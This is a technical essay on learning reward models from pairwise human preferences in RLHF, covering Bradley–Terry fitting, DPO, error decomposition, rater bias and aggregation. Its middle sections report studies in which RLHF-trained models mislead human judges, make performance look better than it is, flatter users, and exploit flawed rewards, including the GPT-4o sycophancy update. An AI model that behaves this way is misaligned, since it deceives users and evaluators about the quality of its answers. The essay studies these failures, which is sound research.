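# Learning a proxy reward from pairwise preferences: bias and how errors propagate

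## The true reward, the comparison and the learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People pick the better of two answers from the model. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those picks so that it can score any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games, where *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the environment's usual reward with a human overseer's preferences between short stretches of an agent's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, the predecessor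 of ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is two sentences long, with instructions to blot the stain and then use cold water and a wool detergent. Answer B is longer and friendlier, with numbered steps, but one step is a soak in hot water, which will shrink the jumper. A rater reads both and picks one, and that pick is the only information about the quality of these two answers that is used in training.

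The true reward, r*(x, y), is how good answer y to prompt x is by the standard the developers intend. It appears nowhere in the procedure. The reward model's score, r̂(x, y), is the proxy reward or learned reward, and the reward error is the difference, e = r̂ − r*. A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy, π₀, is the language model before training against the scores.

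To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers written by about 40 contractors, and this supervised model served as the reference policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these pairs, then trained the policy on its scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using 31,000 prompts without human labels. Most of the ranked answers came from the supervised model, so the reward model learned mainly from the kind of answer the reference policy gives.

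### From picks to scores

Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how picks depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank chess players:

P(y chosen over y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The log-odds of choosing y over y′ equal the difference between their rewards. If answer A's true reward is one unit higher than B's, and raters follow the true reward, they choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73%. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when A's is three units higher.

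Fitting the reward model means choosing r̂ to make the observed picks as probable as possible. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

L(r̂) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))].

If a reward model scores A one unit above B, its loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. If 731 of 1,000 raters pick A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is log(731/269), or about 1.0. With many votes on a single pair, the fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the vote. Real datasets usually have one vote per pair, so the reward model has to pool votes across similar pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences and adds that the scalar reward is a modelling device that should not be confused with human values.

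### What comparisons leave open

Add 5 to the score of every answer to the jumper question. Every gap between two answers stays where it was, and therefore so does every choice probability. The same holds for any function c(x) of the prompt alone:

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal a shift that depends only on the prompt, however many are collected. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the same constant from every score in the dataset so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, but the shift can still differ from prompt to prompt.

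Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A use of the learned reward tolerates an ambiguity if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt passes this test. So does comparing two policies by their average score on the same prompts, since the shift moves both averages by the same amount. Uses that fail include releasing only answers that score above 3, whatever the prompt, sorting prompts by average score to find where the model is weakest, and comparing two models on different sets of prompts.

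In a conversation, the prompt for the second turn contains the policy's own first answer, so a shift that depends on that prompt also depends on that answer. If training adds up rewards over turns, the shift no longer cancels and can arbitrarily favour one first answer over another.

The unit of reward is also arbitrary, and the noise in the raters' choices sets it. Under the formula above, one unit is the gap in reward at which raters pick the better answer 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and the labellers chose independently, they would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6 units. More careful labellers would have produced a larger gap for the same answers.

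One odd consequence, which Skalse and colleagues prove, is that noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones. Raters who never erred would pick the better answer every time, whether it was slightly better or far better, so the data would fix only the order of the answers. With noisy raters, the rate of disagreement also shows how far apart the answers' rewards are. The result depends heavily on unlimited data and on noise of exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

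### From scores to a policy

With r̂ in hand, the developers look for a policy π that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when π equals π₀ and grows as π moves away, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the collapse is unavoidable when one simply maximises reward.

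The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

π̂(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r̂ = β·log(π̂/π₀) + β·log Z. Put this back into the objective, and for each prompt it becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π̂). No choice of π affects the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero exactly when π = π̂. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. A prompt-only shift multiplies every term for a prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), and Z(x) absorbs it, so the shift does no harm here.

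The unit of reward does matter, because the new policy depends on r̂ only through r̂/β. Suppose π₀ gives A and B equal probability and the learned gap is one unit in A's favour. The new policy then favours A over B by 73 to 27 when β = 1, 88 to 12 when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so developers who tune β by looking at the results will correct for a uniform stretch of the scale without noticing it, but no single β can correct for a stretch that varies from prompt to prompt. An error of half a unit in the gap multiplies the odds between the two answers by 1.6 when β = 1 and by 148 when β = 0.1.

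Training a real model only approximates π̂, since nobody can enumerate all possible answers. Best-of-N uses the scores without further training. It draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest r̂. N limits how far the results can move from the reference policy, as β does in the penalised objective. The N draws include an answer from the top 1% by score with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under π₀, because it has only N chances to appear. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores on one prompt, so neither a shift that depends only on the prompt nor a change of unit affects it.

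Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It starts from the rearranged formula, r = β·log(π/π₀) + β·log Z(x). The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is a prompt-only shift and vanishes from the Bradley–Terry probability. What remains is a loss in which the language model's own log-probabilities play the part of scores:

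−E[log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)))].

Minimising it on the comparisons trains the policy directly. The policy still implies a reward, β·log(π/π₀), and any flaw in the raters' picks affects that reward just as it would affect r̂.

### The parts of the reward error

A conditional expectation is an average over only the cases that meet a condition. For example, E[r* | r̂ = 3] is the average true reward of answers that score 3. Bias and variance are defined over many repetitions, each with a fresh set of comparisons and a refitted reward model, so answer A's score differs slightly each time. The bias is the difference between A's average score and its true reward, and the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their average. Because of the prompt-only shift, bias has a clear meaning only for gaps between answers to the same prompt. Regret is the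 true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best available one. If the best policy always gives A, the trained one gives B 40% of the time, and A is worth one unit more than B, the regret is 0.4.

Two intermediate rewards help to locate where the error comes from. Let r_c be the reward function that reproduces the raters' actual choice probabilities when put into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let r_m be the reward function that this kind of reward model would settle on with unlimited comparisons. Then

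r̂ − r* = (r_c − r*) + (r_m − r_c) + (r̂ − r_m).

The term r_c − r* is judgement error, which arises because raters' choices do not follow the true reward. The term r_m − r_c is modelling error, which comes from choices that the fitted model cannot represent. The remaining term, r̂ − r_m, is estimation error, which arises because the number of comparisons is finite.

Some invented numbers for the jumper question show how the errors add up. The true gap is 1.0 in A's favour. Raters like B's tone and numbered steps, and pick A only 55% of the time, so the gap in r_c is log(55/45), or 0.20, and the judgement error is −0.80. The reward model cannot fully separate wool from cotton, and with unlimited data it would settle at a gap of 0.35, a modelling error of +0.15. Fitted to the comparisons the developers have, it gives 0.10, which adds an estimation error of −0.25. The total error is −0.90.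 Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would shrink only the estimation error. A more capable reward model could also remove the modelling error, but with both errors gone A would lead by only 0.20, because the judgement error would remain. In this example the modelling error offsets part of the judgement error, so removing it alone would move the learned gap further from the true one.

The split assumes that some reward function r_c rationalises the raters' choices. This is a real restriction, because log-odds must add under Bradley–Terry. If raters pick answer A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair has a reward gap of one unit, so A and C are two units apart and raters must pick A over C 88% of the time. If they pick A over C at any other rate, no r_c fits exactly, and the boundary between judgement error and modelling error becomes a matter of convention.

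### Preference-trained rewards beside automatic checks

Developers no longer rely on preferences for everything. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline, through open recipes of 2024 that added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, which centred on large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer, typically with a program that tests whether a mathematical result matches the reference or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and keeping learned rewards for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness, where it usually isn't possible. Even so, Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained on a great deal of verifiable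 reward "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

Recent technical reports support this. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checker, they used a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. They trained that reward model on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division of rewards for a model that handles images. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the released model is a checkpoint from a run against an openly available, preference-trained reward model, with a penalty on length. That run used the prompts from a well-known preference dataset but not the human labels, so raters influenced the policy only through the existing reward model.

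The task does not determine which of the two kinds of reward is used, either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used a single preference-trained reward model to score mathematics and chat prompts together, and found that this kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended chat.

Checked rewards only approximate the true reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes such errors by two rates, the chance that a checker rewards a wrong response and the chance that it rejects a right one. It also notes that work in this area often treats the proxy as exact.

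*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the training tests but failed a stricter set. About 48% were verifiably wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). The rest cannot all be counted as errors by the training tests, because the stricter tests also had defects and some programs ran out of time.

A team building a model for corporate use met both kinds of proxy failure on the same instruction-following data, according to *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026). DPO made answers about 1.5 times as long and did not improve compliance with the instructions. The team then switched to a reward from automatic checks. Measured compliance rose quickly, but answers became much shorter and less useful. In one case the model printed the initials the instruction required and never answered the question. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors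 in RLVR*, show that the signals available during such training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a checker accepts, and that correcting these errors takes extra information from audits.

People can read and rerun a rule-based checker to find its mistakes, and it gives the same answer the same score every time. It involves no raters who might misjudge an answer and no finite sample of comparisons to fit, so its reward error is the mismatch between what the program tests and what the developers want. Once training starts, the policy shifts towards high r̂ in the same way whether the score comes from a checker or a learned reward.

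## How raters' choices depart from the true reward

Raters who follow the true reward still pick B, the worse answer to the jumper question, 27% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for mistakes at that rate, so with enough picks they do not distort the learned reward gap between A and B. Judgement error, the part of the reward error that begins with the raters, arises only when their picks depart from this 73/27 split, as when B's friendly tone lowers A's share to 55%.

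### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes vary from rater to rater, so they cancel out when enough people vote. If each rater independently picks the better answer 73% of the time, a majority of three raters picks it 82% of the time and a majority of eleven picks it 95% of the time. Careless clicks that fall equally on both answers shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it.

Systematic mistakes are the ones raters share. Suppose A is better, but B's tone is so appealing that only 45% of raters pick A. The majority then picks A 37% of the time with 11 raters and only 16% of the time with 101, so adding raters makes the wrong choice more likely.

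Agreement between raters does not reveal a shared bias. Two independent raters who each pick A 73% of the time agree 61% of the time. If a shared liking for B's tone leads 90% of raters to pick B, two of them agree 82% of the time. A developer who discards pairs on which raters disagree will therefore tend to keep the biased judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that quality control based on agreement does not remove such a bias.

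Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked whether people's inconsistencies cancel out. In one of their datasets, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

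The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, a gap that random swings would not produce. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result doesn't show which half was nearer the truth, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Developers could not easily identify such raters in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

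### Consequences that raters do not see

The value of advice often depends on what happens after someone takes it, but raters normally judge it before then. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this timing with 200 participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Half used a chatbot trained on feedback given right after a conversation, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome of the purchase.

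Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated again.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

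Buying a product that fails the requirement has a utility of −1, buying nothing has 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product has 1. On average, then, people who used the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Yet their first ratings of it were slightly higher than those for the chatbot that served people far better.

The experiment is an imperfect measure of raters' judgement. Nobody spent their own money, and another language model simulating the customer provided the feedback used to train both chatbots. The first chatbot was also trained to make good first impressions, so raters' judgement error was probably larger for its answers than it would be for ordinary ones.

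Theory gives a reason to expect the pattern more widely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only part of what happens and judges by what they believe happened. They prove conditions under which RLHF must produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, spends effort on making an impression, or both. If the developer knows exactly what the rater misses, the feedback is sometimes enough to determine the reward up to a constant, but in other cases some ambiguity remains however much feedback the developer collects.

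### Mistakes that raters do not catch

Raters sometimes have all the relevant information but lack the time or skill to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 9.4% on question answering and by 14.3% on programming, while the share of correct answers barely rose. People also accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF, and in question answering they more often accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence.

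The researchers also trained models against the true reward, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the training reward caused the problem, not RLHF itself. Because each answer was right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, the experiment also measures judgement error unusually cleanly.

### A liking for length and agreement

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers, including a positive correlation between length and preference in a widely used dataset. This preference is a judgement error only where the extra length adds nothing. The paper also reports a 2025 finding by Bu and colleagues that two ways of making a reward model less sensitive to length both made it worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, the model's failure rate more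 than doubled. Some of those raters presumably wanted the extra detail, and a correlation cannot separate them from raters who were impressed by length alone. The paper names agreement with the user and a confident tone as the features most likely to be entangled with length, which makes it hard to measure raters' preference for any one of the three separately.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people respond to it. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute in which an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either them or the crowd. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a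 chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher in both experiments. Yet those replies reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. In the remaining experiment, researchers told participants that the reply came from either a person or an AI, and this made no significant difference to their willingness to make amends.

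Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these experiments don't show how often people would choose the sycophantic reply from a pair. Participants also judged advice about their own case, or one they imagined as their own, while paid raters often judge answers to a stranger's prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also picks the answer. It defines the bias as a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, so a dataset can look politically balanced overall and still reward agreement on every prompt.

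### The question that raters answer

Developers want to know which answer is better by their own standard, but they may instead ask which one the rater prefers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how much the wording of the question matters. Their subjects learned how many points each object and type of terrain on a grid was worth, then compared short paths of a vehicle across it. The researchers therefore knew the true reward and could hold it fixed while they changed the question.

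Three groups of nine people compared paths. The first group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?", the second chose the path with better immediate outcomes, and the third chose the path that reflected better decision-making. Asking about outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly towards the path that collected more points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

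In a follow-up with ten people per group, some squares sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would focus on the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, choices shifted significantly towards the path with better decisions. The samples are tiny, but they show that a developer can misjudge what a question measures even in a game with known rules.

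A winning lottery ticket is a better outcome than a losing one, but buying either may have been a poor decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this distinction between outcomes and decisions mostly disappears when raters compare single answers, as they usually do for language models, so their result is more relevant to long conversations.

A single answer also does not show how the rater understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their reading consistently, so asking the same rater twice will not reveal the difference. Raters may also choose differently when they know the purpose of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their responses would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach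 it the norms they wanted.

### Rewards that predict choices and train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward model can accurately predict choices that were not in its training data without having learned the true reward. The paper presents preference learning as a causal diagram. Certain features of a behaviour determine its true reward, and the reward, together with the rater's bias and noise, determines the choice. Other features, called nuisance variables, have no effect on the reward but may correlate in the data with features that do. The reward model receives both kinds of feature and can achieve a low error by relying on the nuisance variables. In another version of the diagram, the true reward depends on features that the reward model cannot observe.

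Tien and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program produced 52,326 comparisons per task from a known true reward, without human judgement. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then trained one policy on its scores and another on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
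|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so moving it towards the back of the head also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the movement towards the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the policy that fed the person scored 124, so the failure came from the reward and not from the training algorithm. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement had correlated slightly with reward.

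Hiding features from the reward model did even more harm. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. Noise in the simulated choices also made policies much worse, even though accuracy on held-out choices stayed high.

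The test didn't reveal any of this because the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, and none of them showed a spoon going behind someone's head. When the raters are human, a reward model also scores higher on the test if it copies their shared liking for friendly answers, because the test measures agreement with the raters' choices.

Later work has found the same pattern in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, human judges' approval rose while correctness barely changed. When Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback in a simulated shop, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Tien and colleagues had studied features hidden from the reward model, and Lang and colleagues extended the theory to features hidden from the rater.

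Removing nuisance features has proved harder to apply to other tasks. It greatly improved the reaching robot's performance but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature, distance to the mouth, also mattered to the true reward. Length in written answers is similar because it can be padding in one answer and needed detail in another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with fresher data and changes to how memory was handled. OpenAI believes that together these changes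 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A trial with a small share of users suggested they liked the new version, and OpenAI gave this result more weight than the testers' concerns.

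OpenAI describes such trials as relying on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' ratings favour agreement, a trial that counts those ratings will have the same bias as a reward built from them. A larger trial would not have helped, because users shared the error. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which fits the finding that people rate advice differently once they know how it turned out.

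OpenAI's account does not establish that the thumbs ratings caused the change. It is an "early assessment" that each of several changes "may have played a part", and it includes no measurements and no results from training without the new signal. Thumbs ratings also score one answer at a time, so the case is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from pairs. It does show that a developer released a model that users had rated well and then decided that the ratings had misled it.

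### Whether choices define the target

All these measurements require a true reward, r*, from which raters can depart. One can instead hold that people's choices are the only evidence of what they value, and treat the reward implied by those choices, r_c, as the target. Judgement error, r_c − r*, is then zero by definition. Modelling error and estimation error remain, because a fitted reward can still misrepresent the choices.

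On this view, stable tastes don't count as errors. If people knowingly prefer long and friendly answers, or like being agreed with, a model that responds this way is giving them what they want, and developers who call it a bias are substituting their own taste for the users'. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the experiments on sycophancy, because in the live conversations no crowd had judged who was in the wrong, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

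Conflicting choices are harder to reconcile with the view that there is no true reward apart from people's preferences. Liang and colleagues' participants judged the same conversation twice, once before they knew the outcome and once after. Both judgments express a preference, so someone has to decide which counts. If the better-informed judgment counts, as seems natural, the target becomes what people would choose if they knew more than they did when they rated. Ordinary ratings can miss that target just as they can miss a true reward. Similarly, people who approved a faulty program presumably wanted one that worked, so their choice was a mistake by their own standard.

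Ghafouri and colleagues raise a different doubt, that people often have no settled preference until someone asks. One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, but they object to treating a choice the same way when it depends on the wording of the question or reflects no preference at all. In such cases there is no true reward for the raters' choices to depart from, but maximising r_c still wouldn't benefit anyone.

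Developers do not treat raters' choices as final. OpenAI's written standard of behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked. If r* means the standard that developers intend, they can measure judgement error wherever they can check that standard independently of the raters, for example by testing whether a program works. The case for letting raters' choices define the target is strongest for matters of taste, such as tone, where there is often no independent check.

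## What a fitted reward model recovers from comparisons

Even if developers let raters' choices define the target, they still have to turn them into one score per answer. The Bradley–Terry formula can do this exactly only if the log-odds of the choices add up across pairs, and real raters' log-odds may not. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what the fitted reward converges to when they don't, without assuming that the choices come from any underlying reward.

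### Patterns of choice that one score can express

Each entry in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of entries that have prompt x, y as the chosen answer and y′ as the rejected one. When raters compare y with y′, they choose y at the rate

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

Pukdee and colleagues call ω the conditional preference distribution. It contains all the information about preferences in the dataset, whatever process produced the entries.

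A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce ω exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that appears in the data. The left side is the odds in favour of y. The condition therefore requires each answer to have a strength of its own, h, which stays the same whatever the other answer is. Taking logarithms gives the Bradley–Terry formula with reward log h. One way to test the condition is to multiply the odds around a loop: A over B, B over C and C over A must give exactly 1. Raters who compare A with B on tone but B with C on accuracy can easily break it.

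One way of building a dataset guarantees the condition. If the chosen answer comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected answer comes independently from another distribution p₋, the odds are p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)p₋(y)), which has the required form. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)).

A developer might take every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weak one, without anyone judging the answers. The score then measures how much more often the strong model produces an answer than the weak one does. If the strong model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the weak model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, the scores are log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for A and log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 for B. A greeting that the strong model uses more often than the weak one will also raise the score.

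Conversely, any choices that fit a Bradley–Terry model could have come from two independent sources like these, although the actual dataset may not have been produced that way. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating a lack of independence as a warning sign. If developers produce the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are strongly linked, and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data. The researchers acknowledge that independence is hard to test in something as complex as text.

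### The closest fit, weighted by what raters compare

When no Bradley–Terry model matches the choices, training still settles on something definite. Take one pair for which raters choose the first answer with probability p, while the reward model implies probability q. The average loss on the pair is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the entropy of the raters' choice, does not depend on the reward model. The second term is the KL divergence between the actual and fitted choice probabilities, and it is zero only when q = p. Averaging over the dataset gives Pukdee and colleagues' theorem that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence from the raters' choice probabilities to the model's. The average is weighted by the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair of answers appears for each prompt, regardless of which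 answer raters choose. The fitted reward is a projection of the raters' choice probabilities onto those the model can express, and with unlimited data it is the r_m of the error decomposition.

In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choices so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, but kept the projection the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the fitted reward and the projection fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the unaltered choices.

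Because the average depends on which pairs raters see, changing the pairs can change the learned reward even if nobody's preferences change. For example, a reward model might be unable to tell wool from cotton. Raters choose cold water over hot 88% of the time for stains on wool and 27% of the time for stains on cotton. If half the comparisons concern wool, the overall rate is 57.5%, and the model gives cold water a reward 0.30 higher than hot for both fabrics. If only a fifth concern wool, the rate is 39.2%, and hot water's reward is 0.44 higher.

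The weights matter only when the model cannot represent the raters' choices exactly. If it can, the divergence can be brought to zero on every pair, and any weighting gives the same answer. Even then, the theorem gives no guarantee for pairs with zero weight.

### Raters who disagree with one another

A mixture of people can break the Bradley–Terry model even when every one of them follows it. Suppose 70% of raters favour answer A by 1 unit and 30% favour answer B by 4. The mean reward favours B:

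0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

But raters choose A with probability

0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517,

so the fitted gap is log(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07 in favour of A.

The reversal happens because σ flattens away from zero, since a choice probability cannot exceed 100%. If σ were straight everywhere, as it nearly is close to zero, the choice rate would always favour the answer with the higher mean reward. A preference of 1 unit moves a rater 23 percentage points away from an even split, but a preference of 4 units moves a rater only 48 points. The majority therefore contributes 0.7 × 23 = 16 points towards A, and the minority contributes 0.3 × 48 = 14 points towards B. If the minority favoured B by 40 units, the mean reward would favour B by 11.3, but raters would still choose A 51.2% of the time.

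With three or more answers, the fit ranks them by their win rates. At the minimum of the loss, the fitted model predicts that each answer wins as many comparisons as it does in the data. If the answers in each pair are independent draws from a distribution D, the average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) over opponents y′ equals the share of comparisons that y wins. This average rises with r̂(y), so a higher win rate means a higher reward. Voting theorists call this win rate the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for DPO, adapting earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, and notes that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also describes the Borda count as the limit of the Bradley–Terry fit with infinitely many samples.

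Win rates depend on the opponents. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters:

| | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Answer 2 beats answer 1 in 50.2% of their comparisons, but answer 1 beats answer 3 more often (57.5%) than answer 2 does (52.0%), so answer 1 gains more from comparisons with answer 3. When answers 1 and 2 are drawn equally often, the fit ranks answer 2 first if answer 3 makes up 2% of the draws, but ranks answer 1 first if answer 3 makes up 4%. The ranking depends on how often answer 3 is drawn, however much data is collected.

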